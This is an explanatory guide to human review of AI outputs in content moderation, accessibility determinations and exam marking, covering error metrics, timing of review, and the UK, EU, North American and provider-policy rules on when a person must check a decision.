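# Human review of AI outputs in content moderation, accessibility determinations and educational assessment

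## What human review of an AI output is and why it is asked for

Human review of an AI output means that a person checks what software has returned about a case and has the power to change what happens next. Online platforms use software to find posts that break their rules. Councils, firms and universities use it to check whether disabled people can use web pages, and some organisations use it to sort requests for disability-related support. Some universities and exam boards use it for marking. The software can process far more cases than staff could read, and its results often determine what happens to a person.

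An AI output is what the software returns, such as a label, score, mark, description or recommendation. A decision is the action that follows and affects someone, such as removing a post, refusing extra time in an exam or awarding a grade. The provider develops and supplies the software. The deployer uses it to make or support decisions, and the decision is the deployer's even when no employee looks at the case. The reviewer checks an output and can change the decision.

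### From output to decision

Suppose someone uploads a photograph of racist graffiti on her own front door, with a caption asking whether the neighbours saw who did it. The platform's classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, processes the words in the picture and returns "hate speech, 0.91". The number is a confidence score, an estimate of how likely the label is to be right, and it may not match the classifier's real accuracy. The score has no effect on her until the platform decides how to act on it. The platform may send the post to a moderator, or it may have a standing rule that removes everything above 0.90. If it has such a rule, it made the decision for all those posts in advance, when it chose the threshold.

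In a second case, a council wants to publish an online form for parking permits and runs the page through an accessibility checker. The checker examines the page's code and lists two faults: grey text too faint against its background, and a box without the label that a screen reader (software that reads a page aloud) needs. It lists no fault for the map at the top because the map has a text description, although that description is only the word "map". The list of faults is the output, and the council makes the decision when it publishes the page or holds it back. That decision affects a blind resident who cannot find out which streets the permit covers.

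*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small version of this process for marking. OpenAI's o4-mini model used a grading scheme to award points for answers to real questions from a programming course and a psychology course. Experts from computer science and psychology then received the answers on paper, with the model's points and a sample solution, and had 20 minutes to check 82 of them, or under 15 seconds each. The points are the AI output. In a real course, the university makes the decision when it enters a grade on the student's record, whether or not anyone had time to read the answers.

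The distinction between a prediction and a decision matters in practice. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) in March 2026. The ICO's *What is ADM?* gives the example of a hospital whose system predicts how urgent each incoming patient's case is. The prediction is profiling, and ordering patients by it without meaningful human involvement is an automated decision. The ICO warns that an organisation that mistakes which step is the decision can more easily misjudge whether a person was involved at the right point. For instance, a platform might employ moderators to review every post scored between 0.60 and 0.90 but remove everything above 0.90 without human review.

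Meaningful human review is a check by a competent person who considers the case itself and has the authority, information and time to change the result. Without this check, the decision is solely automated, even if somebody clicks "approve" on each item. Many legal duties depend on whether a decision is solely automated.

### Two senses of "accessibility determination"

An accessibility determination can be about a thing or a person. The first kind is about whether disabled people can use a page, an app or a document such as a permit form. Assessors usually check it against a technical standard such as the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines. The second kind is about whether someone qualifies for a disability-related adjustment or service, such as extra exam time, a benefit or door-to-door transport.

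Errors about web pages and errors about people have different effects. When a checker wrongly passes a page, the people it shuts out are mostly strangers to the council and may leave without complaining. When software wrongly scores a student as not needing extra time and the university accepts the score, the refusal is an adverse decision, meaning one that takes something from a person or denies a request. The student knows about the refusal and has an exam date. Data protection law also applies to a determination about a person, because it relies on personal and often medical information, but generally not to a scan of a page's code.

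### Counting the errors

A false positive is a case that the software flags but should not, and a false negative is one that it should flag but misses. The invented counts below are for a classifier that checked 10,000 posts, 200 of which actually break the rule.

| | Breaks the rule | Does not break the rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 100 (false positives) | 250 |
| Not flagged | 50 (false negatives) | 9,700 | 9,750 |
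| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flags that are right, which is 150 of 250, or 60%. Recall is the share of true cases that the software flagged, which is 150 of 200, or 75%. Accuracy is the share of all posts that the software sorted correctly. It is 98.5%, only slightly higher than the 98% that a program flagging nothing would score.

The same arithmetic works for a checker that flags faults on web pages or software that flags essays as suspected misconduct. It fits marks less well, since a mark can be wrong by one point or by twenty. It also requires right answers to compare against, which people have to supply by judging the cases themselves, and they may disagree on a borderline post or essay.

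### Before the decision, on appeal, or afterwards

Faas and colleagues note that oversight of an AI system can take place at design time, run time or inspection time. For the person affected by a decision, it matters most whether the check comes before or after the decision takes effect.

Review before a decision takes effect can prevent the harm altogether. If moderators look at the 250 flagged posts before removal, up to 100 authors keep posts that the software would have taken down. The 50 missed posts stay up regardless, because nobody has sent them to a moderator. Threats also remain visible while they wait in the queue. If the platform instead hides posts first and reviews them later, the review no longer really happens before the decision takes effect.

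An appeal is a request by the affected person to have a decision looked at again. It adds that person's account of the case, which the earlier stages may have lacked. How much an appeal can repair depends on how much time has passed. If a platform restores a post about an election the day after the vote, the post has still lost the readers it would have had on election day. A university that grants a student extra time after the exam has to offer another sitting. Appeals can also correct only the errors that someone notices and contests, so a low number of appeals is poor evidence that the decisions were right. A student who received ten marks too many has little reason to appeal, and the ICO points out that children, people in financially precarious situations and people with certain disabilities may be less able to understand or challenge a decision.

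In a later audit, people judge afresh a sample of finished cases, including ones that nobody flagged or contested, which lets the deployer find false negatives. Rare errors need large samples. In the example, a random 500 of the 9,750 unflagged posts would contain two or three misses on average, which would show that misses occur but not give a reliable estimate of how many there are. An audit does not help people affected by an error, in or outside the sample, unless the deployer reopens their cases. Its main use is to change the software, the threshold or the instructions to staff for future cases.

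### What a person is supposed to add

The 98.5% in the example is an average over 10,000 posts, most of which were never in doubt. The software is wrong on two in five of the 250 posts it flags, and this is the error rate that applies to an author whose post is flagged. The ICO says more generally of profiling that what is true of a large part of the population may not be true of an individual, and that predictions always carry a margin of error.

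Software also tends to measure a stand-in for the standard people care about, whereas a human reviewer can apply the standard itself. A moderation classifier may have learned what past removals looked like rather than what the rule forbids. The accessibility checker confirmed that the map had a text description but could not assess whether the description was useful. A model that marks from a grading scheme may reward answers that resemble the sample solution and fail to credit a student who reached the same conclusion by an unusual route. In decisions about exam adjustments, a form might record whether an applicant has a particular diagnosis when the question is how the condition affects three hours of writing.

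The item the software receives also leaves out much of the context that decides a case, such as the thread above a post, the purpose of a web page, or a doctor's letter that arrived as a scan. The caption made clear that the woman with graffiti on her door was reporting abuse, but a classifier that processes only the words in the image will treat her post as if the person who sprayed them had posted it.

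The remaining argument for human review is that someone must be answerable for the decision. A student who fails wants to know why. A language model can generate reasons, but a member of staff has to take responsibility for them at a hearing because the model cannot. Faas and colleagues give accountability and the preservation of human judgement as the ethical grounds for oversight, and add the practical ground that people can serve as a fallback when a system fails.

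As software becomes more precise, the argument from averages weakens, but the argument from answerability does not, because it does not depend on the error rate. Every argument except the one from answerability also assumes that the reviewer has something the software lacked. A moderator who sees the cropped photograph without its caption, for example, is no better placed to judge it than the classifier was.

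### People as a source of error

However, people are inconsistent, slow and biased too. Two examiners can give the same essay different marks, and so can one examiner on different days. Officers who decide on exam adjustments may believe a confident applicant more readily than a hesitant one. The ICO observes that automated decisions can be quicker and more consistent than human ones, and can rest on criteria that an organisation can audit and improve.

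Review can also turn correct outputs into wrong decisions. Suppose the moderators spend two minutes on each of the 250 flagged posts, or more than eight hours in total. They correctly release 70 of the 100 harmless posts, but also release 15 of the 150 that break the rule. The platform now removes 165 posts, 135 of them correctly. Precision has risen from 60% to 82%, and recall has fallen from 75% to 67.5%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad a wrongful removal is compared with a missed violation, and a platform may judge that differently for spam and for threats.

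A flaw in software tends to repeat in the same form, so an audit has a good chance of finding it and one correction can remove it everywhere, whereas a tired examiner's lapses may leave no pattern to correct. But the software's flaw keeps repeating until somebody finds it, and the ICO warns that errors in automated processes, such as out-of-date data, can quickly affect large numbers of people. A deployer needs to compare the software alone with the software and its reviewers together, on the same cases. Experiments on reviewers give some idea of what to expect, but a result for a slur classifier may not apply to essay-marking software.

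### How many organisations say they check

The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance*, a draft impact assessment of March 2026, gives figures on human checking and public concern that suggest considerably more than the underlying surveys support. Among organisations that have adopted AI, 84% say they check automated outputs, 67% report significant checking and only 2% report no oversight at all. Among UK adults, 91% are concerned that computers will make important decisions without human involvement.

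The 84% comes from *AI Adoption Research*, a study for the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Interviewers telephoned 3,500 private firms with at least five employees between February and May 2025 (the ICO's footnote gives 2024) and spoke to the person responsible for technology. Of the 700 firms that used AI, 67% said their AI outputs received "significant" human input or checking and 17% said "some", which together make the 84%. Another 10% said "a little".

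These are firms' own accounts, and they mostly do not concern decisions about people. About 85% of the AI-using firms used text generation. In follow-up interviews, a typical check was for the person who had generated a blog post to proofread it. Only a few firms had a set procedure, usually a checklist. The sample excluded education, health and public administration, where much of the marking and most decisions on disability support take place. DSIT did not measure whether the checks found errors.

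In recruitment, however, human review may be missing without the employer knowing. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, the ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those automating recruitment were likely relying on solely automated decisions without realising it. A group of 30 employers cannot give a national rate, but the finding shows how a firm could sincerely report human checking and still have none at the decisive step. The group of businesses using AI has also changed since early 2025. In the UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026), with interviews from October 2025 to January 2026, 41% of businesses that handled digitised data used AI, and 17% of those AI users had no policy on it. DSIT had found 16% of firms using AI, but on a different base,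 so the 16% and 41% figures do not give a growth rate.

A larger problem with the 91% is that it describes only people with very low digital engagement. The ICO's footnote points to DSIT's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), which surveyed two samples. The 91% comes from a sample of 200 people who answered by telephone and qualified by agreeing with at least three of five statements such as "I don't tend to use email". The other sample was 4,947 adults, selected and weighted to represent the UK, who answered online. In that sample, 57% shared the most common worry, that organisations do not hold data securely, so at most 57% can have worried about decisions made without human input.

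The two groups also seem to have been given different tasks. At one point, DSIT describes the online percentages as the share of people who named a risk among their three greatest. In the telephone survey, five risks each drew 88% or more, which would be impossible if people could pick only three. A figure for UK adults would have to come from the separate tables for the online sample, which are linked from the landing page of DSIT's *Public attitudes to data and AI*.

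Other surveys suggest that more people want to be able to appeal to a human than want a human to make the decision in the first place, though the questions differ too much for a strict comparison. In the Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), 59% of people in Britain said that clear procedures for appealing to a human against an AI decision would make them more comfortable with AI. In NatCen's *How does public feel about artificial intelligence (AI)?*, with fieldwork in late 2024, 31% of adults preferred humans to make and explain decisions, a preference that grew with age. Many of NatCen's respondents also thought that people should remain accountable for decisions involving AI, above all in justice and welfare.

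## Finding out whether a decision requires human review

Whether a person must check an AI output before anyone acts on it depends on the kind of decision, the country and the contract under which the deployer uses the software. A deployer can work through five questions in order:

1. Does the output lead to a decision about a person?
2. Would the decision affect that person significantly?
3. Would it be solely automated?
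4. Which laws apply, and what do they require of a human?
5. What do the model provider's terms add?

The questions about the decision, its effect and its automation come from data protection law. A "no" to any of them usually takes the decision outside the special rules on automated decisions, but the deployer should still work through the rest of the list, because the EU AI Act and the providers' terms use different tests. Some rules require a person to review every case before the decision takes effect, while others let the software decide and require human review only when someone affected asks for it.

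### Is there a decision about a person?

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a chapter of its draft guidance, defines "decision" broadly as any conclusion reached after consideration or analysis that may influence what happens next or engage someone's rights. Applying a simple rule that a human has already set does not count as a decision. For example, a business that chooses in advance which payment cards to take has made the decision itself, and its system only accepts or rejects cards. A lettings platform does make an automated decision when its system analyses someone's letting history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour and then allows or blocks a lease, because the system is evaluating the person.

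Marking a multiple-choice paper from an answer key is like the payment cards example, and marking an essay is like the lettings platform example. Removing every post scored above 0.90 depends on more than a fixed rule, because the threshold has no effect until the classifier has evaluated the post. Staff chose the threshold and are responsible for the policy, but none of them has considered the post, so a platform would be unwise to argue that they decided each case when they picked the number.

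The rules on automated decisions about people do not apply when a council declares its parking form accessible, because that decision is about a web page.

It can be harder to tell which step is the decision when one organisation produces a score and another acts on it. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this in December 2023 in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. When the applicant asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA gave only a general outline, arguing that its method was a trade secret and that the bank had made the decision.

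The court disagreed, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the organisation receiving it "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have no effective way to learn how the score was calculated, because SCHUFA would have no duty to explain it and the bank would not know.

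SCHUFA was about credit, so applying it to marks or disability support means reasoning by analogy. Suppose a supplier scores requests for extra exam time, and a university's officers refuse 392 of the 400 requests that score below the cut-off. This 98% refusal rate resembles the banks' behaviour in SCHUFA. The officers may have refused the 392 requests because they were weak, rather than because of their scores, but the university would need evidence that its officers looked at the requests themselves. SCHUFA does not bind UK courts because it was decided after the UK left the EU, but they may take it into account.

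### Is the effect significant?

A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's legal status or rights, for example when an authority refuses a benefit, a permit or housing support. Other decisions count if their effect is similarly significant. The ICO suggests considering the effect on a person's finances, work, health, education, housing, access to essential services, reputation, behaviour and choices. Its examples for education are awarding grades and personalised learning. Recommending the next film on a video service is less likely to count.

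A final exam mark and a refusal of extra time can be significant. A mark on a practice quiz probably is not, unless the university uses it to decide which course a student may take. Removing one holiday photograph from a social network rarely affects the user much, but a trader whose account is suspended may lose most of her sales. The same decision can also affect a child more than an adult.

A platform that suspends thousands of accounts may not know which of them provide someone's income. The ICO advises applying the safeguards to every decision of that type unless the organisation can confidently separate the people who will be significantly affected from those who will not. That usually means treating all suspensions as significant.

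### Would the decision be solely automated?

A decision is solely automated when no human is meaningfully involved in it. Whether involvement is meaningful depends partly on the reviewer's competence, information and authority, and the section on carrying out a review covers how to test these. The deployer must first establish where in the process a person appears. According to the ICO, the involvement must come before the organisation applies the decision to someone, while the result can still change. Designing the system or entering the data it processes does not count.

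In one ICO example, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides whether to issue a warning, so the decision has meaningful human involvement. In another, a bank's system sets credit limits from customer profiles, and staff look at a case only if the customer challenges it. Those credit decisions are still solely automated.

Spot checks leave the unchecked decisions solely automated. Suppose software marks 2,000 exam scripts. If a lecturer re-marks a random 5%, the other 1,900 marks are solely automated. If she instead reads the 240 scripts closest to the pass mark, the other 1,760 marks are solely automated. Either check may be useful, but a deployer that sends only some outputs to people has to determine separately for each route through the system whether the decisions are solely automated.

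Interim measures need the same attention. If software hides a post until a moderator has read it, hiding the post is itself a decision, and whether it is significant may depend on how long the moderator takes.

The ICO has maintained this position in later work. Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising*, a law firm's summary of a November 2026 ICO report, notes that a decision with some human involvement may still fall under the rules on solely automated decisions. A deployer should therefore record what the person did in each case, as the ICO recommends.

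### What EU and UK data protection law require

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect. In SCHUFA the court read this as a prohibition, so it applies even if the person never objects. There are three exceptions:

- the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation;
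- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A university would find either exception hard to use. Under the contract exception, it would have to explain why software alone must mark the exam when lecturers could do it. Under the consent exception, students who fear a worse result if they refuse may not be consenting freely. Unless national law authorises marking by software alone, the safer course in the EU is to have a person review each significant mark before it counts.

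The UK has moved away from this model. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the change took effect on 5 February 2026 and is not retroactive, so the old rule still applies to a challenge to a decision made in January 2026. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the regulator describing the reform as a shift "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

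Article 22A defines significant decisions and solely automated decisions, and Article 22B restricts the use of sensitive data. The safeguards in Article 22C require an organisation to give people information about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention if they ask for it, and let them contest the result. Article 22D allows the government to make further regulations, including on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

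A university in Leeds may therefore be able to let software award a final mark lawfully, while a university in Dublin would struggle to find a lawful way to do so. The Leeds university still needs a lawful basis for using the data, and it must have staff ready to review a mark when a student asks. The drawback is that, as with any appeal, staff see only the marks that students contest.

The UK's permission is much narrower for special category data, which covers sensitive information such as data about health, religion or political opinions. According to the ICO, a solely automated significant decision can use such data, even in part, only if the person has explicitly consented, the decision is necessary for a contract, or the law requires or authorises it. The contract and legal conditions also require a substantial public interest ground. EU law is similarly strict, accepting only explicit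 consent or a substantial public interest with a basis in law, together with suitable safeguards.

Requests for exam adjustments nearly always involve health data. Consent is doubtful if a disabled student must accept automated assessment to get extra time, so a university that wants software to refuse requests automatically needs a specific legal ground. Most will find it simpler to have an officer decide. The UK restriction also covers approvals, so a university that lets software grant requests automatically must meet one of the conditions if the effect is significant.

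The same restriction can apply to content moderation. Posts often reveal a person's religion or politics, and a classifier may infer more than the author wrote. Hunton reports the ICO's view that even an uncertain inference can be special category data when an organisation uses it to infer or act on a sensitive characteristic. An ordinary hate speech score could meet that description, depending on what the system infers about the author.

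### Is the ICO's guidance final?

The ICO published its draft guidance on 31 March 2026 and closed the consultation on 29 May (ICO, 2026). It had indicated that a final version would follow in the summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, but none had appeared by mid-November. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still lists guidance on AI and automated decision-making among its forthcoming products, and the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* also describes it as forthcoming.

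Articles 22A to 22D are binding whatever happens to the draft guidance. The draft shows how the regulator currently interprets them, and details such as its position on spot checks could still change. The previous guidance is available as a PDF through the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) until the new version is final, but it predates the reform.

According to Mondaq, regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the regulator to prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making, but the code is unlikely to take effect before 2027. Courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases, which gives it more weight than ordinary guidance. A deployer writing a procedure now should record which version of the guidance it followed and set a date to check it again.

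### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to their intended purpose. Apart from its bans, its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the uses that make a stand-alone system high-risk. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the eight areas they cover: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

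The education part of Annex III covers four uses:

- deciding admission or access to education, or assigning people to institutions;
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning;
- assessing what level of education a person will receive or be able to access;
- monitoring students and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests.

Software that marks a final exam falls under Annex III's entry on learning outcomes. Annex III does not mention content moderation, web accessibility checks or exam adjustments. It does list systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits or services, which could include disability support. The employment entry covers decisions to end a working relationship, so software that suspends a courier's account may be high-risk, even though software that suspends an ordinary user's account is not.

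Human review does not stop an AI system from being classified as high-risk, according to Arthur Cox's reading of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Review does not change the system's purpose, and human oversight is itself one of the duties that follow from high-risk status. A university that has a lecturer approve every mark may therefore fall outside GDPR Article 22 but still be using a high-risk system. Dividing the work between several programs does not avoid the classification either, because the draft guidelines treat them as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about someone.

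Article 6(3) has a narrower exemption for systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a limited procedural task or prepare material for a human assessment. It never applies to a system that profiles people. A provider could reasonably claim the exemption for a tool that only turns handwritten scripts into typed text, but not for one that proposes a mark, because that tool is performing the listed task.

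Under Article 26, a deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer controls the input data, that data must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The deployer must also monitor the system, and must suspend its use and report if it finds a serious risk. It must keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. Where an Annex III system makes or assists decisions about people, the deployer must tell them. Article 14(4) describes what the provider must enable the overseers to do, which matters for the design of the review.

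These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of 8 July 2026. The regulation was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The duties will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. For high-risk AI that forms part of regulated products, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

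How the list applies in borderline cases remains somewhat uncertain. Duball (2026), in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, reports that the Commission opened its consultation on the draft guidelines on 19 May, took comments until 23 June and gave no date for a final version. The delay does not affect GDPR Article 22, so a university in the EU that lets software award final marks by itself in 2026 cannot use the AI Act's later date as a defence under data protection law.

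### General rules in the United States and Canada

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. Deployers there have to check state law, sector-specific rules and, if they are federal agencies, instructions from the White House.

California's privacy regulator finalised rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025, and businesses that use such technology for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To stay outside them, a business needs a person who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. Otherwise, the business must generally give people notice and explain its use of the technology on request. It must also either let them opt out or offer an appeal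 to a human who can overturn the decision.

In California, a decision counts as "significant" only if it concerns financial services, housing, education, employment or healthcare, so removing a post does not count. Education includes admission, credentials such as degrees, and suspension or expulsion. The underlying privacy law applies to for-profit businesses above certain sizes, so a private testing company may have to comply when a public university does not.

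Colorado's legislature passed a broader AI law in 2024, covering systems that make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in one. Having a person sign off on the decision would therefore not have been enough to avoid the law. After an adverse decision, the deployer had to give reasons, let the affected person correct wrong data, and offer an appeal with human review if technically feasible. In August 2025, lawmakers failed to agree on a revision and postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026. The law was still in dispute then, so a deployer should check the current statute before relying on that date or the original duties.

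The Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 to federal agencies in April 2025. It applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, train the people who operate them, and ensure human oversight and accountability. They must also give affected people access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. The memorandum does not require a person to approve every decision in advance, and it does not bind private platforms or universities.

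Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which applies to federal departments, bases the required level of human involvement on a system's likely impact. A department completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system on one of four levels. At levels I and II, where effects are small or moderate and mostly reversible, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, where effects are serious and hard or impossible to reverse, a human must make the final decision. The directive also covers software that only supports an official's decision, so a department cannot avoid the assessment by calling the output a recommendation.

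### What the provider's terms add

A deployer that uses a commercial language model must also comply with the model provider's terms, which can require human review where the law does not. These are contract terms, so the provider enforces them, for example by cutting off access. A student with a wrong mark would usually have to rely on the law or the university's own rules instead.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November 2026, prohibit the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The prohibition covers decisions, transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect someone's rights, safety, access to essential services or "other consequential interests". The listed areas include education and essential government services. The list does not mention moderation or accessibility, but "such as" shows that it is not exhaustive.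 The prohibition could apply to suspending the account of someone who earns a living on a platform.

Until this update, OpenAI's *Usage policies* referred to high-stakes "decisions". The change to "actions" matters most for software agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves. If an agent closes a student's application because a document is missing, that step can count as a high-stakes action even if nobody at the university thinks of it as a decision. The policy does not define human review or say how thorough it has to be.

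OpenAI also prohibits evaluating or classifying individuals based on their social behaviour or personal traits, including profiling. Adding a human reviewer would not make a prohibited use acceptable, so a platform that plans to use an OpenAI model to score users by their past conduct, and not only to classify particular posts, should clear this with OpenAI first.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to meaningfully review a "High-risk AI Recommendation" before anyone uses it to implement a decision. The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation. To be qualified, they need the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, plus a licence if the law requires one. The deployer must also clearly tell the person affected that AI was used, but need not name the model. These requirements cover eleven areas: legal advice, medicine, finance, credit,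 insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, healthcare access, public benefits and services, and legal status and adjudication.

The education entry covers grading an exam or assessment that determines admission, graduation, licensure or certification, except for multiple-choice tests, as well as findings of academic misconduct and decisions to suspend or expel a student. It therefore covers an essay exam that decides whether a student graduates, but not a weekly quiz. Exam adjustments are not mentioned. The entry on public benefits and services may cover disability support from a government body, but it is less clear whether it covers extra exam time at a university.

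The eleven areas include neither content moderation nor checking a web page against accessibility standards. The policy mentions moderation only in its section on surveillance and censorship, which allows moderation unless it serves a prohibited purpose, such as identifying content for a government to censor. Checking a web page would probably also fall under the exclusion for business operations that do not advise or make decisions about a specific individual.

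Where the law permits, Anthropic does not require prior review for four kinds of wholly favourable decision: paying an insurance claim, approving coverage for care that a clinician has ordered, granting eligibility for a healthcare service, and granting or continuing a public benefit or service. Giving someone part of what they asked for does not qualify. If a disabled person applies for ten hours of support a week and the software recommends six, a qualified person has to review the case. Exam marks are not among the exceptions, so even a top mark needs review if it decides whether the student graduates.

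A deployer may not know that these terms apply. Anthropic's policy also covers businesses that use its models through cloud providers and the end users of products built on them. A university buying a marking tool should therefore ask the supplier which model it uses, whose terms apply, and who has promised to provide the reviewer.

### The questions applied to five cases

The table assumes that each deployer is in the UK or the EU and describes how it uses the software. In the first case, the platform is a general social network and the author is an ordinary user. The Digital Services Act, accessibility law and exam regulators' rules may add further duties.

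UK data protection law may allow the software to award the final exam mark by itself, but both providers' terms require a human check first, which is why those terms belong on the list.

| Case | Decision about a person? | Significant effect? | Solely automated? | What the law requires | What the provider's terms add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Removed post:** a classifier removes everything scored above 0.90 | Yes, the system evaluates what the author wrote | Usually not, but possible if the post affects income or reputation | Yes | If significant, an exception under GDPR Article 22 in the EU or the Article 22C safeguards in the UK, with stricter limits for sensitive data. Not on the AI Act's high-risk list | OpenAI: review if the stakes are high. Anthropic: not a listed area |
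| **Suspended account:** software suspends it, and staff look only if the user appeals | Yes, if the account belongs to an individual | Often, especially for traders and workers | Yes, because the review comes too late | As for the post, if significant. The AI Act's employment entry may apply to a worker's account | OpenAI: review if the stakes are high, and limits on scoring behaviour. Anthropic: review if it suspends a worker |
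| **Page declared accessible:** a checker finds no faults, and the council publishes | No, the decision is about a page | Does not arise under data protection law | Does not arise | No review under these rules. Not on the AI Act's high-risk list | OpenAI: not named, but arguable if the page controls access to an essential service. Anthropic: not a listed area |
| **Refused exam adjustment:** an officer confirms low scores in bulk without opening the medical letters | Yes | Yes, it affects access to education | Yes, despite the officer | In practice, a person should decide before any refusal, because the software uses health data. No AI Act entry names adjustments | OpenAI: review before the refusal. Anthropic: not named, so ask or treat as covered |
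| **Final exam mark:** software marks essays, and a lecturer re-marks 5% | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the other 95% | EU: review each mark unless an exception applies. UK: allowed with safeguards if no sensitive data is involved. AI Act duties apply in the EU from 2 December 2027 | OpenAI: review before the mark counts. Anthropic: qualified reviewer and disclosure if the exam decides graduation or certification |

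## Testing the software and choosing which outputs a person checks

Once a deployer knows which decisions need a person, it still has to find out how often the software is wrong on the deployer's own cases. That error rate determines how much work the reviewers will have and which outputs they most need to see. A provider's accuracy figure is a poor substitute because it comes from different cases, labelled by different people under different rules.

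### Naming the decision and the costlier error

The deployer should first write down what the output will lead to, for example "the platform removes a post" or "the university refuses extra time". It can then compare the two kinds of error by their effects on people. A spam filter that misses an advert does little harm, but a classifier that misses a death threat may do a great deal. In web page checks, the more harmful error is usually passing a page that a blind resident cannot use. Wrongly refusing a disabled student an exam adjustment usually does more harm than giving 30 extra minutes to someone who did not need them.

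A rough estimate of how bad a missed violation is compared with a wrongful removal is enough to judge whether review is worthwhile. In the earlier example of 250 flagged posts, moderators saved 70 harmless posts from removal but released 15 that broke the rule. Their review was worthwhile only if a missed violation is less than about 4.7 times (70 divided by 15) as bad as a wrongful removal.

The ratio also affects which software to choose. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models used as content moderators, Qwen2.5-32B performed best under most conditions, but OLMo-2-7B was preferable when harmful content made up 5% of posts or less. Gemma-2-9B was best only when harmful content was common and missing it had serious consequences. The top model in a general ranking may therefore be the wrong one for a platform's own mix of posts.

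### Comparing the task with the provider's intended use

Providers usually publish what their software is for and where it may fail. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* for Azure AI Content Safety, a moderation service, lists social media, online shops, games, news comments and video sharing as intended uses. It warns that the service may be unable to judge content in context, may miss harm in edited or unclear images, and may be slow to recognize new slang. Each request can contain at most 1,000 characters of text, and shorter texts give more accurate results.

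Software is often used in languages it was not tested in. Microsoft trained and tested the models in English, German, Spanish, Japanese, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese, and warns that quality may vary in other languages. A Polish-language forum could use the service, but would have little evidence about the service's errors in Polish until it ran its own test. Categories that customers define themselves currently work well only in English.

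The deployer also needs to know what the number in the output means. Azure AI Content Safety returns a severity level of 0, 2, 4 or 6, which describes how serious the content is, not how confident the software is in its rating. A platform that removes everything at level 6 and sends level 2 to moderators is routing by seriousness, and may be removing kinds of posts that the software often gets wrong.

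Some uses are prohibited however well the software performs. For example, OpenAI prohibits inferring people's emotions in educational settings except for medical or safety reasons, so a university could not use OpenAI's models to look for nervousness in recordings of an online exam.

Microsoft gives no general accuracy figure for its moderation service because performance depends on the use and the data. It tells customers to evaluate the service on real data before deployment, and recommends using it to support human judgement instead of fully automating a process.

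### Building a local test set

A local test set is a collection of the deployer's own cases, each labeled with the right answer. At least two qualified people should label each case without seeing the AI output or each other's answers. If they see the output first, the test will partly measure how persuasive the software is.

Who is qualified to label the test cases depends on the decision. Posts in Polish need moderators who read Polish and know the platform's rules. A permit form needs an accessibility specialist and preferably someone who uses a screen reader every day. Requests for exam adjustments need officers who can interpret medical evidence. The labellers should also have the whole case, including the caption or the doctor's letter, even if the software will process only part of it. Otherwise the test cannot reveal errors caused by missing context.

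When two labellers disagree, a third can settle the case, but the deployer should record the disagreement. If qualified people disagree on 8% of posts, a claim that the software is wrong on fewer than 1% means little. Disagreements over essay marks vary in size, so they need different statistics, which the section on marks covers.

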